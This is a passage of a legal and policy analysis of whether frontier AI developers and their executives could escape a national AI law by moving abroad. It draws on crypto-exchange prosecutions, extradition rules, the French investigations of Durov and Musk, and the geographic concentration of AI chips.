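BitMEX could have ended the duty by turning Americans away and closing its American operations. In 2015 it said it was leaving the US market, but prosecutors said this was a pretence. The exchange checked each customer's internet address only once, so anyone who passed could later log in from the United States. In September 2018 its records still showed thousands of American accounts. One founder, Benjamin Delo, allegedly kept a customer because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin" and changed his recorded country. BitMEX also had staff in Manhattan until early 2019.

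Prosecutors used BitMEX's Seychelles registration as evidence that the founders knew about the American rules and were trying to avoid them. Arthur Hayes, the chief executive, had allegedly boasted that bribing officials there cost only "a coconut". A lawyer for Delo, another founder, said that BitMEX was not designed to get around US law and that Delo had personally banned hundreds of users with American connections, according to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on US Compliance Charge*. Delo and the other two founders nevertheless pleaded guilty.

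Binance would not say where it was based. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, claimed that its headquarters were wherever he was, according to Shearman's *CFTC Charges Digital Asset Exchange And Its Founder*. The CFTC called this a strategy of regulatory arbitrage. But more of Binance's customers came from the United States than from any other country. In 2019 the company announced it would block them and opened a separate American exchange. Its executives, including Zhao, then planned to help the most valuable customers open new accounts through offshore companies. Binance admitted this when it pleaded guilty in November 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

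Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022, and its criminal penalty was $4.3 billion. On those figures alone, Binance could expect to profit from keeping those users if it thought its chance of being caught was below 37%. The real threshold was probably higher, because heavy American trading also made the exchange more attractive to users elsewhere. A large fine may therefore fail to deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught, which is one argument for making its executives personally liable.

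Both exchanges tried to leave the US while keeping their American customers, because giving those customers up would have been expensive. Keeping them meant that the risk of US prosecution stayed high even after the move.

FTX and Terraform were fraud cases, so prosecutors did not need to show that the company had a duty to register. FTX ran a separate exchange for Americans, but its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, raised money from American investors and lenders, and some customers' money passed through American bank accounts. Terraform's founder, Do Kwon, deceived investors in its coins, including Americans. Fraudsters who raise money internationally would have to avoid American investors and banks to stay beyond the reach of American law, and few large financial businesses can do that.

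### How the founders came into custody

The table includes the founders of KuCoin, another large exchange, whom American prosecutors charged but did not jail.

| Founder and company | How he came into custody | Time from charge to custody | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Reed, BitMEX | Arrested in Massachusetts | 10 days | Probation |
| Benjamin Delo, BitMEX | Flew from Britain to New York to surrender | Almost 6 months | Probation |
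| Arthur Hayes, BitMEX | Flew from Singapore to Hawaii to surrender | 6½ months | 2 years' probation, including 6 months' home detention |
| Changpeng Zhao, Binance | Flew from the United Arab Emirates to Seattle to plead guilty | 1 week | 4 months in prison |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX | Arrested in the Bahamas and extradited | 3 days; 12 to reach the US | 25 years in prison |
| Do Kwon, Terraform | Arrested in Montenegro and extradited | Arrested the day the charges became public; 21 months to reach the US | 15 years in prison |
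| Chun Gan and Ke Tang, KuCoin | Apparently never in custody | None | None |

Prosecutors charged BitMEX's three founders with the same crimes while one was in the United States and two were abroad, which makes the case a small natural experiment. The two abroad delayed facing the charges by about six months. All three then pleaded guilty, received probation and paid $10 million each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025). Hayes, one of the two abroad, got the strictest sentence, probably because he had run the company.

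Prosecutors made it easy for Hayes and Delo to come to the United States. Hayes surrendered under an agreement that released him on a $10 million bond, according to Bloomberg's *Former BitMEX CEO Arthur Hayes Surrenders to Face U.S. Charges* (2021). He waived extradition and kept his passport for travel between Singapore and the United States, according to FXStreet's *Former BitMEX CEO Arthur Hayes awaits trial after surrendering to US authorities* (2021). Delo's bail terms let him go home to Britain, according to The Block's *BitMEX co-founder Ben Delo surrendered to US authorities* (2021). After sentencing, Hayes could serve the rest of his probation in Singapore. Living abroad may have won the founders better terms while they awaited trial, even if it didn't prevent their convictions.

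Zhao had more to lose by surrendering. He lived in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with his three young children and had billions of dollars, most of it outside the United States. He could apparently have stayed there for life, since the UAE had made him a citizen and had no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecutors knew of no case in which the UAE had extradited one of its citizens to the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for Review of Magistrate Judge's Ruling* (2023).

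Zhao came anyway, telling the court that he wanted to "close this chapter". *Defendant’s Opposition to Government’s Motion for Review of Magistrate Judge’s Ruling* (2023), by his lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, gives more practical reasons. The guidelines suggested a sentence of 10 to 18 months, and his lawyers hoped for less. Fleeing would risk further charges and grave consequences for Binance, whose settlement with the government depended on his guilty plea. His wealth and reputation were tied to a company that needed to do business openly.

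Prosecutors doubted that Binance founder Changpeng Zhao would return if he went home before sentencing. A magistrate judge was willing to let him go on a $175 million bond, but a more senior judge ordered him to stay in the continental United States, according to Fortune's *Binance founder Changpeng Zhao must stay in the U.S. for sentencing* (2023). The prosecutors persuaded the senior judge by arguing that a rich man could escape American law if he was in the right country, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can escape it.

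The two founders who faced the longest sentences were arrested abroad and extradited to the United States. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 at the request of the United States. He first said he would fight extradition, but agreed to it after about a week in a Bahamian jail. Kwon was already wanted in South Korea when police in Montenegro caught him with a false passport in March 2023. A long legal fight followed over where to send him. He reached New York on 31 December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Do Kwon Extradited to the United States from Montenegro to Face Charges*.

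Kwon, who had hidden abroad, pleaded guilty in August 2025. Prosecutors asked for 12 years, but the judge gave him 15, according to The Block's *Terraform Labs founder Do Kwon sentenced to 15 years* (2025). *Terraform Labs’ Do Kwon Gets 15 Years in Prison in the US* (Shome, 2025) reported that he would receive credit for 17 months of his custody in Montenegro and still faced fraud charges in South Korea.

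Under the exit condition, founders should surrender when they expect months in prison and hide when they expect decades. These cases are too few, and the crimes too different, to prove that. Zhao risked at most 18 months under the guidelines in return for freedom to travel and a future for his company. An executive facing the Sanders-Casar bill's 20-year maximum would risk much more by surrendering.

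### Founders who stayed out of reach

In March 2024, prosecutors charged KuCoin and its founders, Chun Gan and Ke Tang, who are Chinese citizens. The exchange had served Americans without registering. According to Fortune (2024), prosecutors alleged that KuCoin began checking customers' identities only after it learned of the criminal investigation. Both founders were at large when they were charged.

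KuCoin pleaded guilty in January 2025 and agreed to pay $297 million. Prosecutors let the founders enter two-year deferred prosecution agreements, under which the government drops the charges if the defendants meet the terms. Each man forfeited about $2.7 million and gave up any role in running the company, which had to leave the US market for at least two years, according to The Edge Malaysia. MLex's *US moves to dismiss charges on KuCoin co-founders after compliance with agreement* reported that prosecutors later moved to dismiss the charges because both men had complied.

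Gan and Tang partly escaped punishment, since they lost their jobs and some money but avoided a conviction. They may have got better terms than Zhao because they were in China, because KuCoin was smaller, or because a new administration had just taken office.

Others have avoided arrest. OCCRP's *US* recounts that in 2023 prosecutors indicted two founders of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Police arrested Roman Storm in Washington state, but Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen, was at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Ruja Ignatova, a founder of the fraudulent OneCoin scheme, disappeared in 2017 shortly after American prosecutors secretly charged her, and the FBI later put her on its list of the ten most wanted fugitives.

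Even a full list of charged founders would overstate the risk of working offshore, because prosecutors choose whom to charge. Suppose 100 offshore exchanges break American law, prosecutors charge the founders of ten, and courts convict the founders of eight. The conviction rate would be 80% among those charged but only 8% among all who broke the law. The list also omits exchanges that really did exclude Americans, whose founders were committing no American registration offence. A frontier AI developer, however, would be far closer to Binance than to a typical small exchange, because prosecutors could hardly fail to notice it.

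### Pardons and changes of policy

On 27 March 2025 President Trump pardoned BitMEX's three founders, early employee Gregory Dwyer and the company, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2025). He pardoned Zhao that October. Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says* linked the BitMEX pardons to the industry's hopes for looser regulation under a president who had courted its donors.

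The pardons came too late to spare the founders much punishment. Zhao had already served his four months, and Hayes's probation had ended. BitMEX may have benefited more, because a judge had fined it $100 million only two months earlier. But once founders have seen a president pardon people like them, they may expect less punishment in future. If r is the chance of a pardon and s is the share of the loss that a pardon would remove, the expected punishment is:

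q × L × (1 − r × s)

Suppose an executive has a 50% chance of conviction and would be sentenced to ten years, for an average of five years in prison. A 30% chance of a pardon that would cancel nine of the ten years reduces this average to 3.65 years. If moving abroad would cut his chance of conviction to 20%, it would spare him an average of three years without the chance of a pardon, but only about 2.2 years with it. The prospect of a pardon therefore weakens both his incentive to obey the law and his incentive to move abroad.

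Enforcement policy affects q by changing how many cases prosecutors bring. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing crypto exchanges for their users' crimes or for unwitting breaches of regulations. The policy did not protect fraudsters, and Kwon received his 15-year sentence eight months later. A later administration could also reverse the policy and prosecute conduct that the law still allows it to charge.

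For someone who expects a friendlier government, the main advantage of living abroad may be the chance to wait for it. Hayes surrendered in April 2021, almost four years before the pardons. If he had stayed in Singapore and avoided extradition, he might never have been convicted. But he would have spent those years unable to travel safely, without knowing who would win the 2024 election. An AI executive could also gamble on waiting abroad, particularly if the two main parties disagreed about the law.

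### Whether regulation drove developers abroad

Founders are a small part of the crypto industry. Electric Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, tracks where crypto programmers live using public records of their code and the locations they give online. Its *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) put the American share at 19%, down 51% since 2015, which implies a starting share of about 39%. Asia's share rose from 13% to 32% over the same period. Electric Capital warned that the United States risked losing more ground without clear policy.

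A country's share of developers can fall without any of them leaving. If a country has 400 of the world's 1,000 developers and another 1,000 people start programming elsewhere, its share falls from 40% to 20% while all 400 stay at home. The total value of cryptocurrencies grew from $5 billion to $2.4 trillion after 2015, so an industry that began with many Americans was likely to become more international whatever the United States did. Even Fortune's *The American crypto industry hangs in the balance* (2023), an opinion piece that blamed US policy for a migration of talent, attributed part of the fall in the US share to the industry's growing reach.

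Timing is a better test. American enforcement became much tougher in 2023, when the CFTC sued Binance and the company pleaded guilty. Electric Capital's successive reports seem to show the US share falling faster around then, from 29% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, but these figures come from different editions and are inconsistent. Squiffs's *Developers Are Leaving the United States and Europe for Asia* reports later estimates that put all of North America at only 27% in 2022. That is lower than the earlier figure for the United States alone, so Electric Capital must have revised its data or its method.

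The later estimates of North America's share are 45% in 2015, 27% in 2022, almost 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. The share fell by an average of about 2.6 percentage points a year before 2023 and two points a year afterwards. Relative to the previous year's share, it fell by 7% a year before and 8% after. Tougher enforcement therefore made no visible difference to the trend, though any effect might take more than two years to show.

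The number of US crypto developers fell in 2023 mostly because the industry was shrinking. Worldwide, active open-source crypto developers fell from about 29,600 to 22,266 that year, according to Fortune (2024). If the US share fell from 29% to 26%, the country lost about 2,800 developers, but it would have lost about 2,100 even if its share had not changed. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from two editions, but it suggests that about three-quarters of the loss came from the worldwide decline rather than from the United States becoming less attractive than other countries.

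Europe's experience also counts against regulation as the main cause. In 2023, the EU adopted a licensing regime for crypto companies that the industry often held up as a model of clarity. Asia overtook Europe as the leading region that same year.

None of this rules out some migration. Electric Capital knows the location of only about 110,000 of more than 366,000 developers, and those who moved to avoid prosecutors may be the least likely to say where they live. Researchers could learn more by tracking individual developers across borders, or by checking whether the US share of other open-source programming fell just as quickly. They could also check whether the decline slowed after the 2025 change in policy, as it should have if fear of American law was driving developers away.

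### What carries over to an AI developer

Crypto companies based themselves offshore to avoid American law, and many grew very large there. That supports the claim that software businesses can work around a national law. But prosecutors won convictions against six of the eight founders in the table, because those founders had kept American customers, raised money from Americans, or wanted to travel and do business normally.

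American customers would matter as much under an AI offence based on sales or harm as they did in the crypto cases, and a developer would find them harder to hide. For years BitMEX customers needed only an email address to register, but a bank or hospital that buys an AI system signs contracts and keeps records.

If a law banned training AI models but not selling them, prosecutors could not rely on a company's US customers as they did in the crypto cases. But if the ban covered training overseas, a company's emails about moving to escape it could help prove intent, as the Seychelles registration did in the BitMEX case.

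Zhao could run Binance without naming a headquarters because it had no large sites to build or protect, whereas a frontier AI developer has data centres that are easy to find. The developer's founder might still be safe in a country like the UAE, but the company would also have to get enough chips and electricity there.

Prosecutors in the BitMEX case charged the three founders and Dwyer, their first employee, but not the exchange's ordinary programmers. Prosecutors might treat AI laboratories the same way and charge only the people who chose to break the law. If so, a researcher who took a job at a foreign laboratory would face a much lower risk of prosecution than any founder in the table, and would have little reason to avoid the United States afterwards.

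## Criminal jurisdiction and extradition over technology executives abroad

International law lets a state apply its criminal law to some conduct outside its borders, but its police cannot make arrests in another country unless that country agrees. American prosecutors could therefore charge the founders of offshore crypto exchanges on their own, but they needed another government's help to arrest a founder abroad. An AI executive who emigrated might likewise keep breaking his old country's criminal law while its police could not arrest him without his new country's consent.

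### Grounds for applying a law abroad

States usually claim criminal jurisdiction on one of four grounds. The least controversial is territory, which covers crimes that take place wholly or partly within the country. Megaupload, a file-sharing website founded by Kim Dotcom, rented servers in Virginia, so American prosecutors could claim that part of its alleged crime happened there even though Dotcom lived in New Zealand. They could make the same claim against a developer that moved its researchers abroad but kept renting American data centres.

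A state may also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home, such as an attack by a foreign laboratory's agents on a local hospital. The nationality ground lets it punish its own citizens wherever they are. The United States does this in only some of its laws, including its ban on bribing foreign officials. The protective ground covers foreign conduct that threatens the state itself, such as forging its currency. A legislature that saw superintelligence as a threat to national security might use this ground against foreigners who had not yet harmed anyone, though other governments might well reject such a novel claim.

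American courts do not assume that Congress meant to use these grounds. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they had bought in Australia, although some of the alleged deception took place at its subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not clearly applied the law to foreign share deals. *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps:

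1. The court asks whether Congress clearly indicated that the law applies abroad. If so, the law applies as far as Congress indicated.
2. If not, the court identifies the conduct on which the law focuses. The case can go ahead only if that conduct took place in the United States.

If Congress made it a crime to develop superintelligence but did not mention development abroad, the law would fail the first step. Its focus would probably be development, so it would not cover a company that trained its models in Canada, even if all the managers were American. Congress could close this gap with one clear sentence. *Morrison* and *RJR Nabisco* were civil cases, but criminal courts apply the same presumption. Since *United States v. Bowman* (1922), they have made an exception for crimes such as defrauding the government, which do as much damage wherever they happen.

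Even a law that applies abroad may not cover everyone who helps to break it. Lawrence Hoskins, a British manager, worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. American prosecutors accused him of helping to arrange bribes for Indonesian officials in return for a power-plant contract. The American bribery statute covers only certain foreigners, including agents of American companies and people who act on American soil. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors could not use a conspiracy charge to convict someone outside those groups. Prosecutors persuaded a jury that Hoskins had been an agent of Alstom's American subsidiary, but the trial judge overturned the bribery convictions, and the appeals court upheld her decision in 2022. Hoskins still received 15 months in prison for money laundering, which shows why prosecutors add charges under other laws. An AI law with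 similar limits might not cover a foreign engineer who worked only for a developer's overseas affiliate.

British legislators have been more explicit. Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, any company that does part of its business in the UK, including a foreign one, can be guilty of failing to prevent a bribe, even one paid abroad. The newer offence of failing to prevent fraud also covers foreign companies, but only large ones. Slabe explains that prosecutors must prove that someone associated with the organisation committed a fraud intending to benefit it. According to government guidance, the fraud must also have a link to the UK, such as a victim there.

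If Parliament copied the bribery model for AI, a developer with a London office could be liable for harm its systems caused anywhere. It could escape future liability by giving up its British business. The fraud model would cover less foreign harm, but closing the London office would not protect a developer whose agents harmed people in Britain.

Only organisations can commit these two British offences, and nobody can extradite a company. Prosecutors have to rely on the company's assets, its local business and its willingness to defend itself. Associated Press' *China's Huawei Technologies Faces Racketeering Trial in New York* (2026) reported that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, sent lawyers to the trial after arguing that the charges wrongly extended American authority abroad. The jury convicted it on 10 of 12 counts on 24 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Huawei convicted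 in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). A law professor quoted in Reuters' *Huawei heads to trial in US over Iran dealings, trade-secret theft allegations* thought the penalty could range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The judge will sentence the company in September 2027, nine years after prosecutors secretly charged it.

### How extradition works

To put an executive on trial, the prosecuting country usually needs to have him in custody. If he is abroad and won't come, it can ask for extradition, which normally involves five steps:

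1. The prosecuting country sends a request under an extradition treaty. Some countries will consider one without a treaty.
2. The other country checks dual criminality, which means that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Modern treaties usually require that both could punish it with at least a year in prison. The offences need not have the same name.
3. The country considers the person's nationality. Britain and Canada surrender their own citizens. China refuses to, and France does so only within the European Union.
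4. A court decides whether the request meets the treaty's conditions and whether extradition would violate the person's rights. It does not decide whether he is guilty.
5. A minister makes the final decision, which the person can often challenge in court.

After extradition, the prosecuting country may normally try the person only for the offences for which the other country surrendered him. Lawyers call this rule specialty.

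Suppose Congress bans superintelligence and expressly covers Americans who develop it abroad. An American chief executive moves to London with her team and trains a forbidden model there. Britain has no such offence, so a request based only on the ban would fail. It might succeed if she had also done something that British law already punishes:

| What she did | Closest British offence | What prosecutors would have to allege |
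|---|---|---|
| Trained the forbidden model | None | Nothing they alleged would be enough |
| Told American investors that the training had stopped | Fraud | She lied to them for gain |
| Let her company's agents keep breaking into networks | Unauthorised access to computers | She knew of the break-ins and intended them to continue |
| Ignored warnings before an agent disabled a hospital and patients died | Gross negligence manslaughter | She owed the patients a duty of care, and her negligence was bad enough to be criminal |

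No human intended the attack on Hugging Face and nobody died, so a similar accident would be hard to fit into any of these categories. Some countries punish negligence more readily. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, under which a company's officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. It is doubtful that such an offence could cover a hospital patient killed by another company's software.

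The location of the crime could also be an obstacle. If the alleged crime took place outside the United States, Britain's treaty with the United States requires extradition only if British law also punishes such conduct outside Britain. Otherwise, the British government may choose whether to surrender the person. A fraud on investors in California would avoid this obstacle because part of it would have taken place in the United States.

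Prosecutors seeking extradition from a country that lacks an equivalent offence can sometimes describe the conduct as a more familiar crime. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said she had misled HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, putting the bank at risk of violating American sanctions. Canada had no equivalent sanctions at the time, and her lawyers argued that her conduct would not have been a crime there. In May 2020 a Canadian judge rejected this argument because deceiving a bank in this way could also be fraud in Canada.

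The executive in London might therefore face extradition for fraud, but the rule of specialty would normally protect her from a second trial for breaking the ban. That protection would help her little if she had lied to investors, because American wire fraud also carries up to 20 years in prison. If she had left openly and deceived no one, Britain would probably have no grounds to extradite her. Dual criminality gives the most protection to executives who emigrate to do openly what their own country forbids, and these are the people a ban's supporters most need to deter.

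Other countries could remove this protection by passing the same ban, though that might take a long time. In 1977 the United States made it a crime to bribe foreign officials, but the main industrial countries did not agree on a convention requiring similar laws until 1997.

### Destinations with and without a treaty

The United States has extradition treaties with most of the countries an AI company could most easily move to, including Britain, Canada, France, Switzerland, Japan and Singapore. It has none with China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and its agreement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020. If the offence were only developing AI, an executive might be nearly as safe in a treaty country without the same offence as in a country with no treaty. The difference is much larger for fraud or deliberate hacking.

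The lack of an extradition treaty doesn't guarantee safety, because a government can still deport a foreigner it no longer wants. In 2020 Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian fraudster and social media celebrity, and the UAE expelled him to the United States although the two countries had no such treaty. Changpeng Zhao of Binance had stronger protection because he was a UAE citizen. An American AI executive in Dubai or Beijing could be deported if the host government wanted a favour from Washington more than it wanted the executive to stay.

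### The time and cost of a case

Five well-known cases show how much the result can vary:

| Executive | Wanted by | What happened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Dotcom, Megaupload | US | Arrested in New Zealand in January 2012 | Still untried; lost another appeal in July 2026 |
| Meng Wanzhou, Huawei | US | Arrested in Canada in December 2018; returned to China in September 2021 | Free; the US dropped its charges |
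| Mike Lynch, Autonomy | US | Charged in November 2018; extradited from Britain in May 2023; acquitted in June 2024 | Died in August 2024; his estate is appealing in a civil case |
| Pavel Durov, Telegram | France | Arrested at a Paris airport in August 2024 | Under investigation and free to travel |
| Elon Musk, X and xAI | France | Missed an interview in April 2026 | Not in custody; a prosecutor wants judges to investigate him formally |

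Dotcom has delayed extradition for more than 14 years. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that he could be extradited, and the justice minister signed the order in 2024. On 1 July 2026 the Court of Appeal found no legal reason to block his extradition, leaving him only an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Reuters' *Megaupload founder Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US*. He has lived in New Zealand on bail and launched another file-storage company, but he lost Megaupload on the day of his arrest.

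The likely sentence helps explain why Kim Dotcom has spent years resisting extradition. Bug's *Kim Dotcom nakon 14 godina pravne borbe* puts it at 30 years or more, which the Court of Appeal did not consider shockingly severe by New Zealand's standards. Dotcom also challenged the police's refusal to charge him in New Zealand, where his co-defendants had pleaded guilty under a deal and served their sentences. An AI executive facing a 20-year maximum might likewise spend years resisting extradition but accept a quick conviction in a country with shorter sentences.

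Delay can help an executive who eventually loses, because the law may change in the meantime. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that a company does not infringe copyright merely by providing a service that it knows some people will misuse. George News' *Why the Case Against Kim Dotcom Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), written by a friend of Dotcom, argues that the ruling undermines the case against him. The article acknowledges that prosecutors accuse Megaupload's executives of infringing copyright themselves and encouraging others to do so, which would weaken that defence.

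Lynch was less successful at delaying extradition, but prosecutors still waited four and a half years for him. They accused him of inflating the accounts of Autonomy, his British software company, before Hewlett-Packard bought it for $11.1 billion. After Britain extradited him, he spent about 13 months under guard in San Francisco before a jury acquitted him. He died two months later when his yacht sank. An English court had already found him liable for the same alleged fraud in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower (City AM, *Mike Lynch estate blocked from appealing HPE damages ruling*). In August 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed his estate to challenge the £920 million award on four of 14 grounds (Colliander 2026, *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund*).

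Lynch's acquittal cost him more than five years under criminal charges, a loss that the exit condition leaves out because it counts only convictions. If p is the chance of being charged and F is the cost of fighting the charges, an executive's expected loss is:

q × L + p × F

A careful executive may have almost no chance of being convicted and still worry about the burden of being prosecuted. Moving abroad could increase that burden, since extradition adds years of hearings before the trial. Lynch, for example, would probably have had his verdict sooner if he had lived in California.

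Meng fought extradition from Canada for almost three years while living in Vancouver. She then admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that she had lied to a financial institution, appeared before the American court by video, and flew home to China. The Standard's *Huawei CFO's admissions can be used against company at criminal trial* reports that a judge later allowed prosecutors to use her admission against Huawei, noting that she was still its chief financial officer. Her case shows that an executive can keep her job throughout a long extradition fight and still give prosecutors evidence against her company.

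### The French cases against Durov and Musk

French police did not need extradition for Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, because he flew to Paris. Investigators accused him of complicity in crimes such as drug trafficking and fraud, on the grounds that Telegram moderated its content too little and refused to cooperate with the authorities. They charged him on 12 counts, and judges released him on €5 million bail but forbade him to leave France, according to RBC's *Прокурор рассказала о продолжении расследования дела Дурова во Франции* (2026). The judges lifted his travel restrictions in November 2025, but the Paris prosecutor said in May 2026 that he remained under judicial supervision. He returned in July 2026 for a fourth interview, which lasted more than six hours, and his lawyers said investigators still had no evidence against him, according to Point.md's *Pavel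 Durov a fost din nou audiat la Paris* (2026).

Telegram has become much more cooperative with the authorities since Durov's arrest. Lautier reported in *Sept masculinistes jugés à Paris* that it gave them data on more than 22,000 users in 2025 alone. France apparently changed a foreign company's behaviour without convicting anyone, which supporters of criminal liability can call deterrence. Durov says France uses criminal investigations to suppress free speech. His case gives executives a reason to fear arrest even if they expect an acquittal.

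The investigation of Musk is more relevant to AI because it covers Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Prosecutors began investigating his social media platform X in January 2025 over its algorithms and data extraction. They later expanded the investigation to cover sexual deepfakes made with Grok and complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026). Musk did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April 2026, which he would have been free to leave at any time.

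In May investigating judges took over the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation. If any of the four ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In a book due out in September, Johanna Brousse, one of the prosecutors, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026). Brousse had also led the investigation of Durov.

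Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, saw no real chance that France would have arrested Musk as it arrested Durov, because Durov is a French citizen while Musk is American, and because the American government supports Musk. The second reason is more convincing, since French police can also arrest foreigners in France. In April the US Justice Department refused to help with the French investigation into X, saying it used criminal law to regulate free expression, according to CNA's *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*.

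If France requested Musk's extradition, probably only some of the alleged offenses would meet the dual criminality requirement, under which the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The French investigation includes denial of crimes against humanity, but the US Constitution protects such denial as speech. Distributing child sexual abuse images and fraudulently extracting data from a computer are serious crimes in both countries. An American court might therefore approve part of the request, but the secretary of state could still refuse to surrender him.

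### Living with an outstanding warrant

An executive who is never arrested can still lose a good deal, most obviously the ability to travel safely. American prosecutors had charged Meng secretly, so she had no warning when Canadian police arrested her as she landed in Vancouver, more than 10,000 kilometres from the Iranian business at issue. An AI executive who left to escape a ban could not be sure that prosecutors hadn't secretly charged him too, and every trip to a country with an American extradition treaty would carry some risk. If that risk came to 2% a year, his chance of arrest over a decade would be about 18%.

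Prosecutors can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice, which requests a person's arrest pending extradition. Each country decides whether to act on it. A European arrest warrant is much stronger, because courts in other EU countries must usually execute it within a few months. For 32 categories of serious crime, including computer crime and fraud, those courts do not check whether the act is also a crime in their own country. Moving from Paris to Dublin would therefore give a developer little protection from French charges in those categories, although a new AI offence might not fit any of them.

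Criminal charges can also make it harder for an executive abroad to keep his money. American courts can refuse to let a fugitive contest the forfeiture of his property, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld such a refusal against Dotcom and his co-defendants. The United States still needed other countries' help to seize assets held overseas. Banks also check customers against records of such charges, and some may refuse a loan or close an account. Banks rarely explain these decisions, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

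These burdens last because, under American law, the time limit for prosecution does not run out while a suspect is a fugitive. They would weigh most on a chief executive who has to meet foreign customers and raise billions of dollars. A researcher content to live and work in one country might hardly notice them.

### Retaliation and conflicting duties

A government that prosecutes foreign executives may provoke other governments to prosecute its citizens in return. China detained two Canadians within days of Meng's arrest and released them shortly after she left Canada. It also let two American siblings go home after barring them from leaving China. Canada faced this retaliation for acting on another country's warrant, so a government might hesitate to arrest a Chinese AI executive for the United States.

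The dispute over X has produced milder retaliation. In September 2026 the US government asked to intervene in support of X and Musk in their case against a European Commission decision, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission had fined X €120 million under the EU's rules for online platforms, which are separate from the French criminal case. According to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, a Justice Department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", and the Commission replied that protecting EU citizens was its "sovereign right". American officials are in a weak position to object in principle, since US prosecutors charged BitMEX's founders over an exchange registered in the Seychelles.

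Broad laws can also give companies conflicting duties. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If an AI developer kept its training records there and an American court ordered it to produce them, it might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The same conflict could arise between allies. France, for example, has restricted the transfer of some commercial evidence to foreign authorities since 1968.

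These objections are strongest against a ban that applies to foreigners working legally in their own countries. China would not accept an American prosecution of DeepSeek's engineers for training a model in Hangzhou, and it might copy the law to threaten American engineers. An offence limited to harm within the prosecuting country is much easier to defend, since many governments would prosecute a foreigner who hacked one of their hospitals.

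A legislature that mainly wanted to stop its own developers from leaving could apply a ban to its citizens abroad and to companies they controlled. Other governments would have less reason to object to that, though they could still refuse extradition. The law would not cover foreign researchers who left an American laboratory and continued the same work at home.

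## How compute, capital and talent hold frontier developers in place

An executive who escapes prosecution by moving abroad gains little if his company cannot build advanced AI there. The company needs chips, money, researchers and customers, and the cost of replacing them makes up most of C in the exit condition.

### Where the chips are and who controls them

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 large AI computer systems. The United States had 75% of their combined computing power and China had 15%, while Britain, Germany and Japan had very small shares. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though the researchers think the country shares are broadly right. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat similar figures for China as a minimum because the country discloses so little.

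Customs and production records give a similar result. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two methods have different gaps, so their agreement suggests that the American share is close to three-quarters.

American companies also own chips in other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share only partly overlaps with the 72% located in the United States, because other companies own some of the data centres there. A developer that wanted to avoid both the United States and American-owned data centres abroad would have less than 28% of the world's chips to choose from, and over a third of those are in China.

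Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) identifies the main suppliers:

| Developer | H100 equivalents used | Main owners of the chips |
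|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Its own group |

The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. If 18% of those are outside the United States and China, that is about 3.6 million chips. Anthropic would need a third of them to replace what it used in December 2025, and OpenAI would need nearly half. American cloud companies own some of these chips, and other customers are already using many of them.

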